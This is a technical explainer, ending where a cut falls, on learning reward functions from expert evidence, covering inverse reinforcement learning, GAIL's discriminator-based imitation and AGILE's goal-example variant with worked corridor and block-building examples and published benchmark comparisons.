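# Learning a reward from expert evidence when no reward function has been written

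## What is missing when nobody writes a reward function?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and a designer normally writes the function that computes it. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function that would explain the behaviour of an expert, usually a person. An engineer can then train an agent on the inferred function.

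Learning a reward from expert evidence is unnecessary when the reward is easy to write down. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) give the example of chess, where the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. They contrast this with an example from Paul Christiano and colleagues, a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg, for which there is no obvious formula. Route planning is a commercial example of the same problem, because travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery without stating how. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of estimated these trade-offs from 110 million Google Maps trips.

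### An agent in a corridor

An agent starts in cell 1 of a corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3, with a charger in cell 3. The *state* is the cell the agent is in. There are two *actions*, left and right, and moving into an end wall leaves the agent where it is. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. It can be fixed ("always go right") or partly random ("go right nine times in ten"). A designer who wants the agent at the charger might write a *reward function* that gives a reward of 1 for every step that begins in cell 3 and 0 for every other step.

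Rewards arrive over time, and the usual way to add them up is the *discounted return*, in which each step counts for a fixed fraction γ of the step before:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that always goes right is in cell 3 from the third step onwards, so its return is 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 8.1. An agent that bumps into the left wall once before going right arrives a step later and gets 7.29. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

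Suppose we have the expert's behaviour but no reward function. The expert moves right twice, then presses against the end wall indefinitely. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) define the problem as finding the reward function that best explains the expert's behaviour, given the states, the actions, the rules of movement and a set of recorded trajectories. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Here, a reward of 1 in cell 3 explains it, but so does a reward of 1 for every move to the right.

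An agent that infers a reward, rather than just copying the expert's moves, can use that reward in situations the expert never demonstrated. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. If the robot copies actions, it learns to turn right at a particular junction but has no guidance at a junction the expert never visited. If it infers a reward, it may learn that the expert prefers fast roads with few stop signs, and it can apply that preference on streets it has never seen.

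### An L of red blocks

The corridor reward took one line. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) opens with the instruction "build an L-like shape from red blocks", whose reward would take many more lines. The paper shows four arrangements that satisfy the instruction, with the L in different places and at different angles, and irrelevant blue blocks in different positions around it. Anyone can see at a glance that all four are correct.

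A program has to reach that conclusion by following rules. Suppose the grid is five cells by five, as in the experiments of Bahdanau and colleagues, and an L is three blocks in a line with a fourth at right angles to one end. That shape has eight orientations if mirror images count, and each fits into the grid in 12 places, which makes 96 acceptable Ls. If four blue blocks can go anywhere in the remaining 21 cells, there are more than half a million acceptable states. A short loop can check for all of them, but the definition of an L is harder to justify. Half of the 96 are mirror images, which look more like a J. An L with arms of equal length may or may not count, and neither may an L with a fifth red block attached to its corner. The programmer has to decide every such case in advance, for every instruction in the language, whereas a person looking at a finished arrangement has to decide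 only whether that one is acceptable.

Bahdanau and colleagues concede that a programmer could write a checker for an instruction like this one, with some effort. They are concerned with natural language in general, where a complete checker would require solving language understanding itself. But they ran into the same difficulty with a much simpler vocabulary. One of their tasks used spatial relations such as "north from", and they had to decide whether a block in the top right corner of the grid is above a block in the bottom left. They chose, arbitrarily by their own account, to count only the cell immediately above.

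Their adjacency rule is an *implemented reward*, a program that can score any state. The *intended reward* is the scoring the designers want, whether or not anyone has written it down, and it may differ from the implemented reward. An *observer's verdict* is the judgement a human would give on seeing the agent's state or behaviour. The *learned reward* is the scoring function that a method infers from expert evidence and uses to train a policy. Once trained, it is hard to tell from an implemented reward in use, because it also runs as a program and returns a number for any input, but no designer chose its rules.

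When nobody writes a reward function, training lacks a way to get verdicts often enough and with little effort. People recognise an L at once, but they can't judge as many results as training requires. Bahdanau and colleagues trained an agent for 100 million steps to build block arrangements, and the training procedure needs a reward at each step. A person giving one verdict per second without stopping would need more than three years. The researchers judged only 200 final states by hand in that experiment.

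### Three situations

The same paper happens to contain all three situations in which a learner can stand towards a reward.

Sometimes a reward program exists and the agent trains on it. In the spatial-relations task, for example, the baseline agent received a reward exactly when the programmed check returned "true".

Sometimes the program exists and the researchers hide it from the learner. On the same task, Bahdanau and colleagues used their method, AGILE, to train a second agent on a reward inferred from examples, and kept the programmed check for scoring the outcome. Most benchmarks in the field work this way because a hidden reward lets researchers measure how well the learned one did. Arora and Doshi describe ways to do this. One is to measure the distance between the learned and true rewards, but rescaling a reward changes that distance without changing the best policy. It is more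 useful to compare the behaviours that the two rewards produce.

Sometimes nobody has written a reward function. For the arrangement task, Bahdanau and colleagues used 36 instructions built from words such as "circle", "snake" and "disconnected", which cover about 390 million correct final states. They wrote no reward function, although they could have, and a human judged whether each of the 200 evaluation episodes had ended in the right shape. The task was closer to a simulation of the third situation than a pure case of it, because the example arrangements came from a program that moved, rotated, reflected and recoloured template shapes. That program contained an exact definition of "snake", though it could only produce snakes and not score them, whereas the scrambled egg has no such program.

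In a benchmark, the true reward is a function the researchers have written. When no such function exists, the nearest thing to a true reward is the judgment an observer would have given, and a learned reward can at best estimate that judgment.

### The evidence that stands in for a reward

*Expert evidence* comes in two kinds here. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of an expert's states and actions, such as (1, right), (2, right), (3, right) and so on in the corridor. A *goal-state example* is a state in which the task is complete, without the actions that led to it, such as the agent in cell 3 or a picture of a finished L. Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in 2016, learns from demonstrations, while AGILE learns from goal-state examples paired with instructions.

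A demonstration holds more information than a picture of a finished L, but some of it is unwanted. Gammelli and colleagues point out that a robot learning from a human expert may be physically unable to carry out the expert's actions. The picture avoids this problem because it contains no actions, but it also doesn't show how the expert got there, including how long the route was and what the expert took care to avoid.

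### Visits, randomness and imperfect experts

Three further ideas recur in nearly all of this work, and the corridor is small enough to compute each of them.

The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t)

Under "always go right" with γ = 0.9, the occupancy measure is 1 for (1, right), 0.9 for (2, right) and 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1 for (3, right). These entries sum to 10, as they do for every policy with this discount. The return is the sum of each entry times the reward for that pair, here 8.1 again. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return under every reward function, which makes the measure useful when the reward is unknown. One can estimate the expert's occupancy measure from demonstrations, but not from goal-state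 examples, because they leave out the path.

*Entropy* measures how random a choice is. For a policy π in state s it equals −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s). A policy that always goes right has entropy 0. One that goes right nine times in ten has 0.33, and a coin flip has 0.69, the maximum for two actions.

Entropy enters because real experts make poor moves. If a method assumes a perfect expert, a single step to the left rules out every reward that favours cell 3. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual remedy, which is to model the expert as someone who maximises return plus a bonus for entropy. The result is the *soft-optimal expert*, who takes better actions exponentially more often, but not always:

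π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, including everything that follows. The sum runs over all available actions a′, and the temperature σ sets the weight of the entropy bonus.

Suppose an agent in cell 2 has one move left and receives 1 for ending in cell 3 and 0 for ending in cell 1. With σ = 1, the soft-optimal expert goes right 73% of the time. Its expected reward of 0.73 plus its entropy of 0.58 totals 1.31, compared with 1 for always going right (1 plus 0) and 1.19 for flipping a coin (0.5 plus 0.69). The expert goes right 98% of the time with σ = 0.25 and 55% of the time with σ = 5. As σ approaches zero, the expert behaves more and more like the perfect expert, which always goes right. For very large σ, it chooses almost at random, so its choices carry almost no information about the reward.

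Gleave and Toyer describe the model as treating the expert's poor moves as random mistakes. Economists derived the same formula from a different assumption. Rawat and Rust trace it to work by Daniel McFadden in 1973 and by Rust in 1987, in which a person always picks the best option but also values things the observer cannot see. Both assumptions give the same choice frequencies. But if we want to know what a human would have approved of, it makes some difference whether the expert stepped left by accident or for a reason missing from the data.

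### What the early papers assumed about the expert

Stuart Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. According to Arora and Doshi, he was thinking of computational models of human and animal behaviour, and he argued that a reward carries over to a changed environment better than a policy does. The survey *Inverse Optimization* (2021) places his paper first in a series of margin methods. These methods assume that the expert is already doing as well as anyone could, and they look for a reward under which the expert's actions earn more than any alternative.

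Andrew Ng and Russell kept that assumption in 2000. Their paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defines the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior", and two of its three algorithms require the expert's entire policy as input. To choose among candidate reward functions, they favoured a large margin and penalised large rewards, because they considered simpler explanations preferable. This is a sensible tie-breaker, but the researchers chose it themselves rather than learning it from the expert.

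Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm finds a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, even though it might never recover that reward. The argument assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, w·φ(s, a), where one feature could be "the agent is in cell 3". The return of a policy is then w·μ, where μ lists the discounted amount of each feature that the policy accumulates. If the learner's μ lies within ε of the expert's, and the weight vector w has length at most 1, the two returns differ by at most ε, whatever the weights are. This step does not require a perfect expert, but the search for weights can fail without one. The search looks for a reward under which the expert beats every policy found so far, and Gammelli and colleagues note that for a flawed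 expert there may be none, in which case the search can return weights of zero. The guarantee also depends on someone having listed the right features, which is most of the original problem for the L of red blocks.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Brian Ziebart and colleagues dropped the assumption that the expert is perfect. They assumed instead that the probability of a whole trajectory grows exponentially with its reward, so mediocre routes are less likely but still possible. When each action has only one possible outcome, as in the corridor, this model is the same as the soft-optimal expert. Gleave and Toyer show that when outcomes involve chance, the 2008 version is biased towards risky actions because it also counts the environment's randomness as entropy. Ziebart's later causal version counts only the randomness in the expert's own choices.

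## What does GAIL recover from demonstrations?

Ziebart's causal model yields a reward, but an engineer still has to run reinforcement learning on it to get an agent that acts. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) asked why anyone who only wants the behaviour should learn a reward first. Many inverse methods run a full round of reinforcement learning each time they adjust the reward, which takes a lot of computation, and researchers then often judge the methods by how well the resulting agent acts. Ho and Ermon worked out what learning a reward and then running reinforcement learning on it accomplish together, and designed GAIL to do that directly.

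*Behavioural cloning*, which predates GAIL and needs less computation, trains a policy to predict the expert's action from the state. Like the city robot at an unfamiliar junction, a cloned policy can fail in states the demonstrations don't cover, and its own small errors keep leading it into such states. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) contrasts cloning, which fits the expert's policy directly from the demonstrations, with its own adversarial method, which searches over reward functions and learns how the environment responds to actions before it plans.

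### From an inferred cost to matched visits

Ho and Ermon work with a cost c(s, a), which is a reward with its sign reversed, and allow it to be any function of the state and action. Their inverse step solves

max over c, min over π: −H(π) + Σ (ρ_π(s, a) − ρ_E(s, a)) · c(s, a) − ψ(c)

Here H(π) is the policy's discounted entropy, ρ_π and ρ_E are the occupancy measures of the agent and the expert, and the sum is the agent's expected cost minus the expert's. For a given cost, the minimisation finds the soft-optimal agent. The maximisation finds the cost under which even that agent does badly compared with the expert. The last term, ψ, is a *regulariser*, which penalises some cost functions more than others. Without it, the cost function would fit chance features of a small set of demonstrations.

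The derivation depends on swapping the order of the two operations. The expression is convex in the occupancy measure (bowl-shaped, with one lowest point) and concave in the cost, and for such expressions a standard theorem gives the same value whichever choice comes first. If the policy comes first, the maximisation over c depends only on the difference between the two occupancy measures. Mathematicians call the result the convex conjugate of ψ:

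ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = max over c of Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E) · c − ψ(c)

Inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning therefore produces the policy that minimises

−H(π) + ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E)

The cost no longer appears in this formula. An agent that trains on the inferred cost ends up with a pattern of visits close to the expert's, and the regulariser determines what "close" means.

If ψ is constant, it favors no cost function over another, so an arbitrarily large cost can magnify even a tiny difference in visits. The penalty is then infinite unless ρ_π equals ρ_E. Only one policy produces a given occupancy measure, so the agent has to act exactly as the expert does.

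When ψ is constant, the problem is to maximise entropy while visiting every state-action pair as often as the expert does. The inferred costs are the *dual variables*, or Lagrange multipliers, of those constraints. The cost of a pair rises while the agent visits it more often than the expert and falls while the agent visits it less often, until an agent that minimises its own costs visits every pair at the expert's rate. Gleave and Toyer derive the same result for rewards built from listed features, where the multipliers are the reward weights.

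Suppose an expert always stays in one state and goes left 80% of the time and right 20%. An agent that maximises reward plus entropy will do the same if the reward for going left is log 4 ≈ 1.39 higher than the reward for going right. This difference reproduces the expert's behaviour, but the derivation doesn't require it to be the expert's reason for going left.

### A regulariser that turns the problem into classification

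Exact matching is of little use in practice. Demonstrations cover a tiny part of a large environment, so the expert's estimated occupancy is zero for almost every state-action pair, and the agent would have to avoid every pair missing from the recordings. Ho and Ermon show that the apprenticeship method of Abbeel and Ng solves the same problem with a different regulariser, which is zero for weighted sums of the chosen features and infinite for all other costs. That method works in large environments but still depends on someone choosing the right features.

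GAIL's regulariser allows any cost below zero and depends on the expert's data. It is easiest to understand after a change of variable, c = log(1 − D), where D(s, a) lies between 0 and 1. The regulariser then adds up the following charge over the expert's visits:

−log(1 − D) − log D

The charge is lowest at D = ½ and grows without limit as D approaches 0 or 1. When we substitute it into the formula for ψ*, two terms cancel and leave

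ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = max over D of Σ ρ_π · log(1 − D) + Σ ρ_E · log D

This is the usual score for the *discriminator*, a classifier that receives state-action pairs from both sources and outputs the probability D that a pair came from the expert. Ho and Ermon instead define D as the probability that the pair came from the agent, and the two definitions are easy to confuse. Bahdanau and colleagues first compared AGILE with a "GAIL-style" reward of log D, and later corrected this to −log(1 − D).

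Up to a constant, the best score a discriminator can reach equals the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* between the two occupancy measures. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. It is zero when they coincide and stays finite however much they differ. GAIL searches for the policy that minimises the divergence minus an entropy bonus λH(π), where the designer chooses the weight λ. Generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, use the same arrangement, in which one network generates data such as images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones.

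### The training loop

GAIL starts with the expert's trajectories, an untrained policy and an untrained discriminator, and repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs.
2. Adjust the discriminator slightly, so that D rises on the expert's pairs and falls on the agent's.
3. Give each of the agent's pairs the reward −log(1 − D) and use reinforcement learning to improve the policy slightly, with the entropy bonus if λ is above zero.

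For the third step, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far the policy can move in one update. The loop avoids the heavy computation of the older methods because it never solves a whole reinforcement learning problem for a fixed reward. Only the second step uses the demonstrations, so they affect the policy only through the discriminator.

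For a fixed policy, we can work out the best discriminator one pair at a time. The part of the score that involves a given pair is ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D). Its derivative, ρ_E/D − ρ_π/(1 − D), is zero when

D(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / (ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a))

The reward −log(1 − D) then equals log(1 + ρ_E/ρ_π), so it depends only on the ratio of the expert's visits to the agent's. The reward for a state-action pair is high if the agent visits it less than the expert does, and low if the agent visits it more.

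### Left and right

This is easy to compute for the expert who goes left 80% of the time, because with only one state the occupancy measures are proportional to the action probabilities. Suppose the agent starts by going left half the time. The best discriminator gives 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) = 0.615 for left and 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) = 0.286 for right, so the rewards are 0.96 and 0.34. The agent should therefore go left more often, and the table shows how the rewards change as it does.

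| Agent goes left | D for left | D for right | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.615 | 0.286 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| 70% | 0.533 | 0.400 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| 80% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.471 | 0.667 | 0.64 | 1.10 |

The advantage of going left shrinks as the agent approaches the expert, disappears when they match, and reverses if the agent overshoots. The policy therefore has to move in small steps. An agent that maximised the first row's reward would always go left. Only the expert would then go right, so the best discriminator would output 1 for right, and the reward for going right would be infinite.

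Going left earns 0.96 at the beginning and 0.69 at the end, although the action and its consequences haven't changed and a human observer would have no reason to judge it differently. The reward falls because the agent has changed. GAIL's reward for a state-action pair depends on how much less often the agent currently produces that pair than the expert does.

### What remains in the final discriminator

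Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), the last of whom co-authored GAIL, state in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the discriminator D converges to 0.5 for all state-action pairs given unlimited data and computation, so nobody can extract a reward function from it. The regulariser makes this unavoidable. Once the occupancy measures match, the difference ρ_π − ρ_E is zero and only the regulariser's penalty is left, which is lowest when D is 0.5 everywhere the expert goes. D therefore loses the 1.39 difference in reward between left and right, which inverse reinforcement learning would have kept.

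In the corridor with the charger, the matched discriminator gives a reward of 0.69 for going right in cells 1, 2 and 3, so it does not single out the charger. Neither the expert nor the agent ever goes left, so the formula gives 0/0 for that action and the output depends on how the network generalises. A new agent trained on a frozen copy of this discriminator would not reliably learn to reach cell 3. The discriminator served as a training signal while the agent still differed from the expert, but GAIL keeps only the policy at the end. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a later method, gives the discriminator a special form so that a reward can remain after convergence.

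*C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) models the training loop as a system of differential equations and proves that the matched state is not a resting point when λ, the weight on the entropy bonus, is above zero. When the reward is flat, only the bonus acts on the policy, and it pushes the agent towards randomness. In the left-right example with λ = 1, the system balances where the agent goes left only 61% of the time, and the rewards for left and right still differ by 0.43. With λ = 0.001, the agent goes left 79.96% of the time and the gap is 0.0014. So some preference can survive in the discriminator, but only to the extent that the agent fails to match the expert. The same analysis shows that setting λ to zero makes the matched state a resting point again, although that doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

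Real discriminators also fall short of the ideal because researchers train them on limited data and stop early. With four demonstrations of 50 steps each, a flexible network could memorise the expert's 200 pairs and give them high values however well the agent imitates. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) suspect in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* that this kind of overfitting is one reason why adding expert data to the policy's own training brought so little benefit. D would then stay away from ½, but it would hold a record of particular demonstrations, which is not much closer to a goal.

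A discriminator's output can also stay near ½ when the agent behaves nothing like the expert. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained GAIL on Klask, a tabletop game in which two players steer magnetic pegs. The agent played poorly and mostly drifted to the centre. They then took recorded expert moves and varied only the distance between peg and ball. The discriminator's output fell steadily as the distance grew, with a perfect rank correlation, but only from 0.52 to 0.50, which lowered GAIL's reward from about 0.74 to 0.69.

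Sohm and colleagues conclude that probing a discriminator can reveal useful features even when it fails as a reward. Closeness to the ball was one of the terms in the handwritten reward behind their expert. They don't claim that the narrow range caused the bad play, because the agent could command speeds five times higher than the expert could. The agent used its maximum speed on 99.65% of its steps. An ideal discriminator could have told the agent from the expert by speed alone, so the values near ½ can't be a sign of successful imitation here.

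Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, tested the final discriminator more directly. They trained GAIL on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and saved the discriminator every five rounds. They also trained an agent on the true reward and recorded its behaviour at every stage, from clumsy to skilled. They then scored all of this behaviour with each saved discriminator. The early discriminators were better at distinguishing poor behaviour from the expert's, while the final one gave poor behaviour a higher reward than good behaviour. They attribute this to the discriminator forgetting what it had learned about clumsy behaviour, since it no longer receives examples of it late in training. They rescaled each discriminator's rewards to run from 0 to 1, so the plot shows that the ordering was wrong but not how large the differences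 were.

They also measured how often a learned reward and the true reward agree on whether a policy update was an improvement. The test changed the simulated gravity, which makes it harder than reusing the reward in the original environment. GAIL's final discriminator agreed with the true reward on 26% of updates for Ant, a four-legged robot, and on 60% to 70% for three other robots. Averaging the discriminators from throughout training, and modifying them to limit what they encode about the environment's physics, raised agreement to between 91% and 94%. Earlier discriminators therefore contained information about the task that the final one had lost.

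### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. Three were classic problems with few variables: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link pendulum and driving an underpowered car up a hill. The other six used the physics simulator MuJoCo, and the hardest was a humanoid with 376 observed quantities and 17 continuous controls. Ho and Ermon used TRPO to train experts on each task's true cost function, then recorded demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each.

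"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" compares GAIL with behavioural cloning and two apprenticeship methods that use linear costs, feature expectation matching (FEM) and game-theoretic apprenticeship learning (GTAL). All methods trained policies of the same size. The table gives the average scores for the smallest set of demonstrations in each MuJoCo task. Scores are the negative of the true cost, so higher is better.

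| Task (demonstrations) | Random | Expert | Cloning | FEM | GTAL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (4) | −282 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 |
| Hopper (4) | 14 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 |
| Walker (4) | 1 | 6,717 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 |
| Ant (4) | −70 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid (80) | 123 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 |
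| Reacher (4) | −43 | −4 | −11 | not reported | not reported | −67 |

On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, GAIL reached at least 0.7 in nearly every setting. On Humanoid it matched or slightly exceeded the expert with every set of demonstrations, while cloning stayed below 60% even with 240 demonstrations. Of the three classic tasks, the pole task has several ties in the detailed scores, and the other two have some settings where FEM is marginally ahead, although the paper's text claims that GAIL always did better than the other methods.

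Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm has to touch a target, was the exception. With four demonstrations, GAIL scored worse than a random policy, and its results varied enormously between runs. An entropy bonus with λ = 0.001 raised its average score to −32, still far below cloning's −11. With 11 demonstrations, the two methods were about equal. Ho and Ermon derived GAIL from a maximum-entropy theory, but they used no entropy bonus on the other eight tasks. Without the bonus, the ideal discriminator ends up giving every input the same score.

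GAIL needed few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. Training took 25 million state-action pairs on tasks such as Hopper and 75 million on Humanoid, which Ho and Ermon found comparable to what TRPO needed to train the experts on the true cost.

The true costs were hidden from GAIL during training, but they were used to train the experts and to score the agents. Each expert was therefore a program that had optimised a known function. The experiments are strong evidence that GAIL can reproduce such an expert's behaviour from a few recordings. They didn't involve human demonstrators or human judges. The reported scores are for policies, so we can't tell from them whether the discriminators would have been any good as rewards.

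### Later results on performance

Other researchers have found GAIL harder to use than these scores suggest. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes a series of refinements meant to make it more stable. One of them, *C-GAIL*, adds a term that pulls the discriminator's output towards ½. On five MuJoCo tasks with four demonstrations each, it sped up training and reduced the swings in performance. Its proof of stability covers only a simplified, one-step problem.

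In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) compared several methods on four simulated robots, giving each method the same tuning budget. GAIL did worse than behavioural cloning on three of the robots, scoring 421 against 629 on Ant, 13 against 1,006 on Hopper and −863 against 509 on HalfCheetah. It did slightly better on Walker, scoring 281 against 220. They recommend trying non-adversarial methods first.

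The comparison differs from the 2016 experiments. Arulkumaran and Lillrank used AIRL's reward formula in their version of GAIL. Their demonstrations came from a million recorded steps thinned by a factor of 20, against at most 1,250 pairs in the original Hopper and Ant tests, and large datasets favour cloning. Their reinforcement learning algorithm was also weak. When trained on the true reward in Walker, it scored 536, less than half the demonstrator's 1,107.

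Orsini and colleagues got much better results from the same family of methods through a wider search, in which they varied more than 50 design choices and trained over 500,000 agents. On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant, well-tuned versions performed excellently even without extra restraints on the discriminator. The way observations were rescaled often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm. Ho and Ermon had expected that starting from a cloned policy would speed up learning considerably, but Orsini and colleagues found little gain, because the untrained discriminator usually ruined the cloned policy within the first updates. They chose the best settings by scoring agents on the true reward, which isn't possible when no reward function has been written.

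A high score may have little to do with what the discriminator has learned. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) points out that reinforcement learning can often solve a benchmark task as long as the reward is always positive, which is true of −log(1 − D).

Most of these experiments used programs as experts. Orsini and colleagues also had human demonstrations for two tasks, in which a simulated five-fingered hand opens a door or hammers a nail, and the best design choices for these were different. Smaller discriminators and more protection against overfitting helped with human data. GAIL's original reward also worked better than AIRL's, which had been best with demonstrations from programs. Orsini and colleagues suggest that this is because people pause, vary their approach and take as long as they like, while the agent has to run for exactly 200 steps. The agent may be unable to match the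 human's occupancy measure at all, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite however large the mismatch. They acknowledge that two tasks are too few for a general conclusion. In both, the discriminator also worked better when it received only the states and not the human's actions, perhaps because the agent had to make a similar movement at a different speed.

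## What does AGILE recover from examples of finished tasks?

GAIL needs recordings of an expert performing the task. AGILE, short for Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples, keeps GAIL's pairing of a policy with a discriminator but replaces the recordings with examples of finished tasks. Its training data are pairs (c, g), where c is an instruction such as "put a red circle above a blue square" and g is a goal state, given as an image of a grid that satisfies the instruction. The same instruction can appear with many different goal states. The agent also gets practice problems, which contain an instruction and a starting grid but no solution.

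The discriminator D(c, s) takes an instruction and a state and outputs the probability that the pair came from the examples. Bahdanau and colleagues train it to minimise

L = average over the agent's stored states of −log(1 − D(c, s)) + average over the examples of −log D(c, g)

The stored states sit in a *replay buffer*, a memory of up to 100,000 pairs from the agent's recent attempts. It holds every state the agent passed through, not just the last one of each attempt. Apart from its sign, the loss is GAIL's discriminator score, so the best discriminator has the same form as before. For a given instruction,

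D(c, s) = e(s) / (e(s) + b(s))

where e(s) is the share of the examples that show state s, and b(s) is the share of the agent's stored states that are s.

After every step, the agent receives a reward of 1 if D(c, s) is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so it does best by reaching an accepted state early and staying there. The reinforcement learning algorithm is A3C, which trains one policy from several copies of the agent running in parallel.

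In the corridor with the charger, every example would show cell 3. An agent that goes straight there spends 28 of the 30 steps of an episode in cell 3. The best discriminator then gives 0 for cells 1 and 2 and 1/(1 + 28/30) = 0.52 for cell 3, so only the charger earns a reward. GAIL's matched discriminator gave the same reward for going right in all three cells. AGILE's discriminator can still tell the charger from the other cells because the agent has to start in cell 1, so its states can never match examples that contain only cell 3. But 0.52 is only just above the 0.5 threshold for a reward, so a small error in the discriminator could remove the reward.

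### What AGILE changes in GAIL

AGILE's discriminator takes the instruction as an input, so one discriminator can provide the reward for hundreds of tasks, including tasks described by new combinations of familiar words. Its inputs include the state but not the agent's actions, so a correct arrangement gets the same reward however the agent built it.

AGILE also replaces GAIL's logarithmic reward with the threshold at 0.5. Bahdanau and colleagues originally justified this change by mistakenly taking GAIL's reward to be log D. An agent building an L passes through many obviously unfinished states. If D is 0.0001 in such a state, log D is −9.2, so the agent would receive a large penalty for every necessary step. Under the correct GAIL reward, −log(1 − D), the same state earns 0.0001, so this argument for the threshold fails. Bahdanau and colleagues now expect that the GAIL reward would work,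 although they haven't tried it. They did try other thresholds, and D itself as the reward, with slightly worse results.

The threshold affects how the reward changes as the agent improves. GAIL's reward for a state shrinks gradually, whereas AGILE's stays at 1 until the state becomes more common among the agent's stored states than among the examples, and then drops to 0.

### Correct states labelled as wrong

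A *false negative* is a state that the observer would approve but the discriminator is trained to reject. AGILE produces false negatives whenever the agent succeeds, because the loss counts all of the agent's stored states as wrong.

An invented example, which is not from the AGILE paper, shows the effect. Suppose an instruction has 100 goal states and the examples are spread evenly over them, so each makes up 0.01 of the examples. The agent has learned to reach ten of them, and half of its stored states fall on those ten, which is 0.05 each. For each of the ten, the best discriminator gives

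D = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05) ≈ 0.17

This is below 0.5, so the agent earns nothing for reaching the 10 goal states it visits, even though an observer would approve all 100. The other 90, which it never visits, have D = 1 and would still earn the full reward.

To reduce the damage, Bahdanau and colleagues rank the stored states by D, discard the top 1 − ρ, which look most like successes, as probable false negatives, and use only the rest as negatives. They call ρ the *anticipated negative rate* (it is unrelated to the occupancy measures ρ_π and ρ_E). At ρ = 25%, the discriminator trains on the lowest-scored quarter, so getting 128 negatives requires drawing 512 stored states and discarding 384. The paper's pseudocode doesn't match this definition, because its formula draws only 171 states.

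In the example, the filter works because the scores, though too low, still rank the states correctly. Wrong states never appear among the examples, so they have D = 0 and rank below the ten goal states, which have D = 0.17. The lowest quarter therefore contains only wrong states, and D for the goal states rises to 1. The table shows what happens as the agent spends more of its time in the same ten goal states.

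| Goal states as a share of stored states | D for each of the ten, no filter | D for each of the ten, ρ = 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.67 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.12 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Above 75%, there are too few wrong states to fill the lowest quarter, so the negatives again include correct ones. The reward disappears at 77.5%. These are percentages of states, not episodes. An agent that reaches the goal in every 30-step episode and stays there fills only about a third of the buffer with goal states if it takes 20 steps to arrive, and 80% if it takes six.

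The filter also discards useful negatives. Early in training, nearly all of the agent's states are wrong, but with ρ = 25% the discriminator never trains on the three quarters of them that it rates highest, including states such as an L with a gap in it. If ρ is too small, the discriminator never learns to reject near misses.

The calculation assumes that the discriminator can score every state separately. A neural network generalises, and if it gave all 100 goal states the same score, D would be 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67 even without the filter. So false negatives do harm only if the network can distinguish the agent's correct states from the examples. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) explains that it learns to do this because, once the agent succeeds as often as the expert, success no longer distinguishes the two, and the discriminator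 can lower its loss only by learning quirks of the expert data unrelated to the task.

### How much harm do false negatives do?

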